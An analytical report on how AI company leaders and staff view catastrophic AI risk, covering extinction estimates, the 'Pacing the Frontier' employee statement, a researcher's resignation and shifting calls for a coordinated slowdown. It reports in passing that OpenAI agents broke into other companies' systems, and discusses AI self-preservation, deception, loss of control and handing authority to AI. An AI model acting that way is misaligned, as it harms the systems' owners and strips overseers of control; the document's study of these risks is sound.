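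| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | None given | Cyberattacks, then nuclear and biological risks, then loss of control | July and October 2026 |
| Musk (xAI) | 10–20% that AI destroys humanity | Extinction | September 2026, second-hand |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | None given | Centralised AI that replaces much of society | July 2025 |
| Wang (Meta) | None given | A "handover" of society to AI | November 2026 |
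| Suleyman (Microsoft) | None given | AI with too much autonomy to contain | November 2025 |
| Mensch (Mistral) | None given | People losing skills | 2025 |

### How likely is a catastrophe?

People in the industry use "p(doom)" to mean their personal estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. Journalists most often compare Amodei's figure with Musk's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, for example, reports that Amodei gave his as 25% in 2025 and that Musk has gone as high as 20%.

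Amodei and Musk were estimating different things, so Amodei's higher number doesn't show that he is more worried. His estimate is for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people would survive. Musk's is for the destruction of humanity, at least as Senator Ted Cruz remembers their conversation in TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). If extinction is only one of the outcomes Amodei had in mind, his estimate for extinction alone could be anywhere from zero to 25%.

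Musk's current estimate is also unclear. When The Economist asked in July 2026 whether he still saw a 10–20% risk of killer robots ending civilisation, he did not dispute it, according to Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克：别按停止键 享受这段旅程* (2026). This is weaker evidence of his view than a new estimate would be, and killer robots are only one way AI might destroy humanity.

Neither figure was reported with a deadline. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave one in September 2026, when he put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030. This error more than doubles the annual risk implied by Hubinger's estimate, because a 10% risk is about 1% a year over ten years but more than 2.5% a year over the four years to 2030.

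Amodei himself now objects to thinking of the danger as one fixed number. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the image of developers throwing "grim cosmic dice" and says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". This may look like a retreat from 25%, but the two statements are compatible, because an overall estimate depends on how likely people are to choose well:

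P(disaster) = P(good choices) × P(disaster if choices are good) + P(bad choices) × P(disaster if choices are bad)

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 2% if companies and governments choose well and 50% if they choose badly. Someone who thinks good and bad choices are equally likely should estimate the overall risk at 26%. Someone who thinks good choices are 80% likely should estimate it at about 12%. They agree about the technology, and their estimates differ only because the second person has more faith in companies and governments.

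Shendruk's main complaint is that none of these figures is based on data, and she is right that nobody can calculate a rate from past AI catastrophes. Axios adds that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the difference between Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25%. A difference between 10% and one in a million would matter a great deal, because it would determine whether a company thought expensive precautions were worthwhile at all. Mensch may well be at the low end of that range, but he has talked about AGI as a matter of faith, which is hard to turn into a probability.

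### What would cause it, and how soon?

Amodei and Hassabis fear nearly the same things and differ mainly in emphasis. Hassabis treats loss of control as a later problem, while Amodei regards the swarm of OpenAI agents as an early case of it. Zuckerberg worries instead about concentration of power, which a laboratory could cause even if it passed every test for biological weapons and deceptive behaviour. Mensch worries about lost skills, which would not usually count as a catastrophic risk.

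The leaders disagree less about timing than about causes. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Hassabis said in October that today's systems are too weak to cause major damage, but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security does not catch up. He estimated that AGI is four years away or possibly less, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Pachocki expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development within the next few years.

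These forecasts are for different events, and widespread hijacking of computers would be far less severe than human extinction. Still, all three men expect serious trouble before the early 2030s, perhaps much sooner. If any of these forecasts is roughly right, AI developers have far less time to settle on a standard than the sixteen years governments took to deal with CFCs.

### Can people keep control?

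Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Hassabis is confident that people can solve the technical problems if they have enough time, but he thinks the current race leaves them too little. Pachocki promises less, saying that OpenAI will look for technical solutions and will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to, but that the problem needs wider intervention.

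Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without arguing for it. Amodei did offer part of an argument in his September essay. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when studying a model's alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he believes another year or two of work could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reason to want more time, but it does not show that anyone can control a system much smarter than its makers.

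Some of the doubters work for these same companies. Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's alignment team, has said that the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. Axios quotes him as expecting that people will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. Amodei could accept Christiano's statement, since it concerns what happens if the work is not done. Hubinger's remark is harder to reconcile with his employer's optimism. On control, Amodei sounds closer to Hassabis, a competitor, than to Hubinger.

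Even so, neither Amodei nor Pachocki has called for an outright stop. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), Pachocki says the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

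### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Human control of AI became the subject of a public quarrel on 25 November 2026, when Axios published Madison Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited an old product slide, disclosed in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

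Mills contrasted this with remarks by rival executives. Wang had written on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman had said earlier in the month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Castro reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He thought the Axios report had blurred two separate issues. He called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. His view on letting AI carry out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was mixed, because in many cases it would save lives. He also wanted limits on AI that builds new AI without enough supervision.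 Axios stood by its report.

He then accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", by which he meant repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of products as everyone else (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Suleyman, a competitor, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

Altman and Amodei gave the same two-word answer on whether AI should govern. Their companies are also moving in the same direction. OpenAI announced in September that its agents were doing so much of the work that several internal teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with problems (Fortune, 2026). The company stressed that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Anthropic says it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

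The leaders do seem to disagree somewhat about particular decisions. Amodei told The New York Times in February 2026 that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. He has also suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources. But he has said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than a machine would. Altman and Wang were talking about society as a whole, and it is unclear from their remarks what they would want for a hospital or an air-traffic control room once AI had become demonstrably safer.

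Part of the quarrel also came from confusing a prediction with a recommendation. Someone who expects people to lose control may be working hard to prevent it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that only some of the people who expect one think it would be good. Musk makes a similar prediction when he says that people will be "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent machines, though he also backs technology that would connect human brains to computers so that people could keep up.

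Everyone involved had reasons to speak up that had nothing to do with belief. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately annoyed by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed a public backlash, so defending human agency helped them politically. Amodei was making his most significant public remarks since Anthropic's stock market listing the week before, and the shares fell below their offer price that day. He could hardly have ignored the claim that he favoured rule by machines. Most of the dispute over who should govern therefore looks like positioning, while the narrower difference over which decisions to automate is probably sincere. The case for a deeper split rests largely on what unnamed Anthropic employees are said to believe, and Amodei denies sharing that view.

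### Do the leaders divide by company or by issue?

The leaders of AI companies take different sides depending on the question, which suggests that each company does not have its own settled view of the danger. Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who compete with Amodei for customers and staff, all publicly backed greater caution about self-improving AI in 2026. Suleyman sided with Amodei in November, although he and Altman both want people to remain in control. Musk gives a probability of extinction and Hassabis does not, but both have warned about AI for years while building it.

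Commercial interest is also a poor guide to which of these leaders believe what they say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, and that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made it. Self-interest could explain support from either a leading company, which might want to keep its rivals behind, or a trailing one, which might want a chance to catch up.

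Mensch and Zuckerberg differ most clearly from the other leaders. Mensch doubts the premise that the others share, while Zuckerberg accepts that superintelligence is coming but worries more about who will own it. Their statements in the table date from 2025, before AI agents began breaking into real systems, so their views could have changed since. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all accept that a catastrophe is possible, and disagree mostly about how hard it will be to keep control of AI and how much time is left.

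## What do the people who work at these companies believe?

The people who build frontier models can refuse work, warn the public or join a rival, and any safety standard relies on them to notice when a colleague breaks it. The limited public evidence about their beliefs comes mainly from surveys of AI researchers in general, a petition that more than 1,300 AI company employees signed in 2026, and remarks by a few people who quit or spoke up. None of these is a random sample of staff at a frontier developer, so they can't show what the typical employee thinks.

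### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys are by AI Impacts, a research group that asks machine-learning researchers for forecasts. In 2022 the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. When the question named loss of control over AI as the cause, the typical answer rose to 10%. It should have been no higher than 5%, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Many researchers probably had no settled estimate and reacted to the wording.

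*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents in a later and larger AI Impacts survey gave a catastrophe more than a 10% chance. It also cites a median forecast of 2061 for when AI would exceed human performance. By contrast, Michael Tontchev, who leads work on safety tests at Meta, wrote in July 2026 that superhuman AI would probably arrive within three to ten years. The AI Impacts surveys are now mostly useful as a record of past opinion.

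Field ran a smaller survey to find out why experts disagree. It went to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, and that humans could always switch off a system that misbehaved. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

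Respondents who knew the least about AI safety research were also the least worried. For example, Field asked about "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew the term well believed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

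Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, rather than from rejecting it. The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety. Field also tested whether reading changes opinions by giving each respondent one of four short passages, chosen at random, and asking the same questions again. One passage was an argument about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and another was a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, which does not support Field's explanation, though a few minutes' reading may be too little to change anyone's mind.

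Very few of Field's respondents worked in industry. The percentages in the paper fit a sample of 86 rather than 111, which would mean that 14 respondents were industry engineers and researchers and eight were safety researchers. On average, the industry group rated the statement "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" at 3.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. The industry group also disagreed more strongly than any other group that safety work wastes time. Fourteen people from unnamed companies are too few to represent the staff of OpenAI or Google.

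One of Field's results does help with interpreting the later petition, because it suggests that people can want precautions against a danger and still think others exaggerate it. Some 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated. These figures total 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements.

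### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several rival AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about deliberately slowing, though not necessarily stopping, frontier AI development. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a "real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed for a coordinated slowdown of automated AI development.

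The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praised this as good drafting because people could sign without thinking a slowdown was due or endorsing any particular view of the risks. He also concludes that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. Some certainly are, but the statement is poor evidence of how many, because calmer people could sign it too.

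In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" was too vague. Soares thought the public would take it to mean models that break out of a test and hack a company, while some signatories would have in mind machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought that was the right choice.

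The list of signatories grew quickly and then slowed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy that a GitHub user saved on the first day, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August. Of the first-day signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Only 18 worked anywhere else, including one anonymous employee of Mistral. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing.

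Two years earlier, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed an open letter, six of them anonymously, according to The Hill. The roughly hundredfold increase in signatures by 2026 does not show that the number of worried people grew as much. The 2024 letter accused the companies of silencing their staff with confidentiality agreements, so signing it meant criticising an employer. The 2026 statement accused no company, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. It also came out about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

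### Dividing by headcount

Anthropic supplied nearly half of the first day's signatures although it is a much smaller company than Google. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, adjusted for size by dividing a slightly later count by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn that day:

| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures | Signature rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
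| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

By these figures, an Anthropic employee was about three times as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee and five times as likely as a Google employee. Trask gave no rate for Meta.

In the Google row, the signatures come from anyone at Google, including a security officer in the cloud business, but the headcount of about 10,000 can only be DeepMind's or something close to it. DeepMind's own rate must therefore be lower than 1.9%. LinkedIn's numbers are also rough, since they depend on what people put in their profiles.

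Better headcounts would not turn the rate into a measure of belief, because somebody who agrees with a statement may still not sign it:

signature rate = share of staff who agree × share of those in agreement who sign

Suppose 60% of staff at both Anthropic and Google agreed with the statement. If about one in six of those people signed it at Anthropic and about one in thirty did at Google, the signing rates would be 9.8% and 1.9%. The whole difference would come from who heard about the statement and felt free to sign it, not from a difference in opinion.

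There are good reasons to expect such a difference. Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed, so an Anthropic employee who added their name was agreeing with the company's leaders. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on prominent people, which would lower the signing rate at any company with a large sales or support staff. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, and some of them may have feared trouble at work.

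The count gives a minimum for how many employees are concerned. Hundreds of people at each of three competing companies signed the statement that AI progress might escape control, though some gave only their employer's name. The signatories included safety researchers, but also OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, so concern is not confined to Anthropic or to safety researchers. The count does not show that the other 90% of Anthropic's employees disagree, because it does not distinguish opponents from people who never saw the statement.

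### What the signatories wrote

Seventy of the first day's signatories added public comments, which show how much disagreement the common wording covered.

| Company | A more alarmed signatory | A less alarmed signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Elizabeth Edwards-Appell: building machines smarter than people before anyone can control them is "insane and suicidal" | Jeremy Hadfield: the current pace is not yet dangerous, but it could become so |
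| OpenAI | Leo Gao: the world is in a "deadly race" and must slow down together to survive | Dylan Moore: the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance |
| Google | Swante Scholz: the company may be feeding a race that makes catastrophe much more likely | Danny Sawyer: deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good |
| Meta | Michael Tontchev: the controls needed for superhuman AI are not on track to be ready | Nate Kratzer: good outcomes are the most likely, but the risk of catastrophe deserves attention |

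They also feared different things. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed dangers to jobs, democratic institutions and the environment, and wanted binding regulation. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he was wary of how governments might use the technology. Ullas Gargi, an engineer at Meta, took the ozone treaty as a model.

They also disagreed about what should happen next. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and concluded that "they don't want a pause". But David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development.

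People who write comments probably hold stronger views than those who only sign, so the 70 comments may exaggerate how much staff disagree. Still, the comments make it hard to speak of a single "Anthropic view" or "OpenAI view".

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, also signed on the first day. Six weeks later he resigned and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he thought neither company was acting responsibly. By 9 September his post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). More senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023 (Fortune, 2026), but none had reached so many readers.

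Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Calcalist quotes him as saying that "many" at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race". He said they reasoned that no rival would be as responsible as they were, so Anthropic had to get there first.

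If Coxon is right, OpenAI's staff race to develop AI because many of them do not take the danger seriously enough, while Anthropic's staff race because they do take it seriously and distrust everyone else. An outsider could not tell these beliefs apart by watching how fast the companies train models. Anthropic's reasoning also favors the course that would make it the most money, so it is hard to know how much the belief influences what the company does.

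Few people have worked at both companies, so Coxon's comparison deserves some weight, but it is one man's impression of his colleagues. He worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, so some of the contrast may reflect when he was at each company. By the time he wrote, more than 300 OpenAI employees had signed the July statement.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", attributing the belief to the company, and gave his own estimate of the risk of extinction within ten years as above 10%. He also wrote that Coxon was "correct", although his ten-year estimate extends well past the end of the decade. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on oversight of AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.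 He said that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and no reliable way to align them.

Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The July list seems to support this, since so many executives and chief scientists signed it, but the organisers had sought out prominent people. Anthropic's most senior people include founders who left OpenAI over safety, so their concern may have led to their seniority, rather than growing as they rose and learned more. Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public. Both men were in a position to know some of these people, but neither gave evidence that an outsider could check.

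Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing" by a company about to sell shares. Coxon is the hardest of the three to accuse of fear marketing, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Employees who stay have mixed incentives, because frightening claims can make a product sound powerful, but investors would not be pleased to learn that the company has no plan for controlling it.

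Sincere beliefs can also be wrong. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, who was appalled by Hubinger's post, recalls in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he heard in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

### Do staff differ more between companies or within them?

Anthropic's staff are probably more worried on average than staff at rival companies. They signed the July statement at a higher rate, Coxon found them more aware of the stakes than his colleagues at OpenAI, and the company began with people who left OpenAI over safety. Each of these signs is weak on its own, but all three support the same conclusion.

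Views may well differ more within each company than between companies. Edwards-Appell and Hadfield, who both work at Anthropic, disagree more than Amodei and Hassabis seem to. A person's job may matter more than their employer. In Field's survey, safety researchers and industry respondents differed by two points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and industry respondents differed by only 0.3. However, the safety group was tiny and came mostly from a fellowship programme for people interested in AI safety, so the survey probably exaggerates the gap. Settling the matter would require asking random samples of staff at each company the same questions and recording each person's job.

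Hiring and resignations also sort people by belief. InterCapital describes the largest early case, in which seven OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021, citing differences over safety. Moves like this can open a gap between companies without changing anybody's mind. For example, two companies might each have 100 employees, of whom 30 are worried about catastrophe. If ten of the worried employees move from the first company to the second, the worried share falls to 22% at the first (20 of 90) and rises to 36% at the second (40 of 110), but stays at 30% across the two companies combined.

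A departure from an AI company does not always reflect a judgment about AI. When Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic, he wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, Gizmodo reported. No count of staff opinion includes the people who never apply to AI companies because they think the work is wrong.

Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to stay quiet or "call for different conditions". If the most frightened of them quit the industry instead of changing employers, the companies' remaining staff will be calmer on average, even if nobody has found a reason to be less afraid.

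## How have the companies' public statements about risk changed since 2023, and why?

Most of these companies have kept the same leaders since 2023, so readers can compare what the leaders say now with what they said then. Sam Altman's statements have changed the most, from alarm to optimism and back to alarm, while Mark Zuckerberg's have changed the least.

### From licences to "disastrous"

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A Future of Life Institute review of company statements lists Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis as signatories, along with several of their co-founders, two co-founders of xAI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. It does not list anyone from Meta or Elon Musk, although Musk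 told senators that September that there was "some chance – above zero" that AI would kill everyone.

Signing carried no obligations. Altman went further in his Senate testimony the same month, urging lawmakers to require federal licences and outside audits. In July Amodei warned Congress that AI could help people create biological weapons within two to three years. By contrast, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called talk of existential risk "complete B.S." in 2024. That year Zuckerberg classed deception by AI among "longer-term theoretical risks", though he thought the worry about biological weapons made sense.

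In May 2025, Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, although he had asked for licensing, a form of government approval, two years earlier. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that year, he predicted that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society adapts quickly. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out.

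Other leaders did not soften their warnings. Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" because it lacked urgency, and Hassabis said he was very worried about AI systems that deceive people.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a much more demanding statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The institute's review names only one company leader who signed, Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer Z.ai. Because the review concentrates on leaders, it doesn't reliably show how many ordinary employees signed. But the institute had strong reason to publicise a signature from Altman, Amodei or Hassabis, and the review mentions none. These three had endorsed an earlier warning that required nothing of them, but apparently did not support banning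 a product they were trying to build.

OpenAI's tone had begun to change again by November 2025, when the company wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and that research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause would depend on well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopping together and verifying that the others had stopped, as a summary from Fudan University explains. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic took treaties on intermediate-range nuclear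 missiles as a loose model but gave few specifics.

OpenAI changed its public position on slowing AI development in July, after its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Altman told reporters on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown with White House officials. He added that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the staff statement "Pacing the Frontier", which makes the statement less independent of management than it looks.

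On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked the agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and one of the hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic committed only to the first step, giving outside evaluators that access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

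*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, though he had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed by 12.30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct, though he thought the details needed work.

Zuckerberg refused to join the calls for a coordinated approach. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him as saying that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at its own pace. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months for safety and security reasons, without first asking its rivals to do the same. He also urged companies to use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing towards self-improving AI.

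The second part of Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the government could block training or release. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Their proposal is much closer to the licences Altman wanted in 2023 than to his 2025 testimony.

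| Company | 2023–24 | 2025 | September–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | License and audit developers | Government approval would be "disastrous" | Slow down together and limit superintelligence |
| Anthropic | AI may soon help people make biological weapons | Governments lack urgency | Pass a law to slow the frontier |
| Google DeepMind | Treat AI as seriously as climate change | Deceptive AI is "incredibly dangerous" | A slowdown is the right direction |
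| xAI | AI might kill everyone | AI will end up in charge, not people | "Dario is right" |
| Meta | Fears of extinction are "complete B.S." | Superintelligence raises "novel safety concerns" | Each company should set its own pace |

OpenAI changed both its description of the danger and the remedy it proposed. Anthropic described much the same danger throughout, but Amodei, who thought in 2023 that a pause made little sense, has since asked for a legal speed limit. Musk and Hassabis also changed their proposed remedies more than their views of the danger. Meta has become slightly more willing to discuss advanced risks. Zuckerberg now treats racing towards self-improving AI as unsafe, but he still rejects a joint response.

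### New evidence or a new political climate?

The companies say their statements changed in 2026 because their models did. If so, the leaders should have become more alarmed soon after alarming results, and competitors who saw the same results should have become more alarmed at about the same time. Both happened. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism when it disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Altman said the July break-in was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei pointed out that models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the leading developers' programming.

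New evidence explains the earlier statements less well. Amodei himself says the models of 2023 were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so the extinction statement must have rested on forecasts. Models then became much more capable, yet Altman sounded calmer in 2025. Seeing people use chatbots without disaster may have reassured him, but that would hardly explain a reversal on licensing. Zuckerberg also had access to reports of the 2026 incidents, and they did not persuade him to coordinate with anyone.

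Altman's reversal on licensing fits the political climate better. Senators in 2023 wanted to hear about danger, whereas the administration that took office in 2025 wanted to beat China. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, recalls that some of the "least sensible voices" rose to the top when worry about AI peaked in 2023–2024, and says a backlash was inevitable. If leaders simply adapt to politics, they should have sounded alarmed again once voters became alarmed. Berkowitz notes that the September declarations came 51 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. By backing moderate rules, the companies might have headed off harsher ones.

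However, the White House still opposed a slowdown in September, so the companies were defying the part of the government with the most immediate power over them. Politics also explains little of what Amodei has said about risk. He warned of catastrophe in 2023 and again in 2025, after such warnings had gone out of fashion. The remedies he proposes have varied more, and seem to depend on what he thinks governments will accept.

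### Investors, share offerings and marketing

Up to 2025, OpenAI's leaders talked less about extinction as the company approached the stock market, as might be expected of a growing company with investors to reassure. The pattern did not hold in 2026, when Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The real reason for the delay may have been financial, but Altman also endorsed a slowdown that weekend, which he had no need to do if his only concern was to please investors.

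The idea that share offerings made executives play down danger fits Anthropic even less well. Amodei published his first essay about two months before the company's shares began trading. The second came less than two weeks afterwards (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the offering had such an effect, it should have appeared in essays published this close to it.

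Commercial position may explain more about Meta, since a company trying to catch up has little reason to support a slowdown. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places Zuckerberg close to Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who wants AI companies to "run as fast as they can". Refusing to coordinate was also legally prudent. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, points out that plaintiffs suing four of Meta's rivals now make much the same argument as Zuckerberg did.

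The most cynical explanation is "fear marketing", which critics accused Hubinger's post of in September. Quartz read *The Adolescence of Technology* partly as a "positioning statement". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

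Other big sellers of AI have played down its dangers, however, which counts against the idea that companies warn about risk to sell their products. Huang has profited from the AI boom as much as anyone, and he dismisses the danger. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", when Microsoft had already invested heavily in OpenAI. Altman talked less about extinction while OpenAI was raising enormous sums.

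A reputation for caution is more obviously useful than fear, and Amodei is open about how Anthropic uses it. He says that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become interested in the same practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Recruiting this way gives Anthropic a commercial reason to keep talking about danger, since caution only attracts people who think there is something to fear. But a sincere person would also use this method, so it is not evidence that Amodei is pretending.

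David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, suspects a different motive. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules whose fixed costs only they can absorb. Mandatory evaluators and audits would be easier for Anthropic to afford than for a start-up. But a sincere effort to prevent catastrophe could have the same effect, since the most powerful models come from the companies with the most money.

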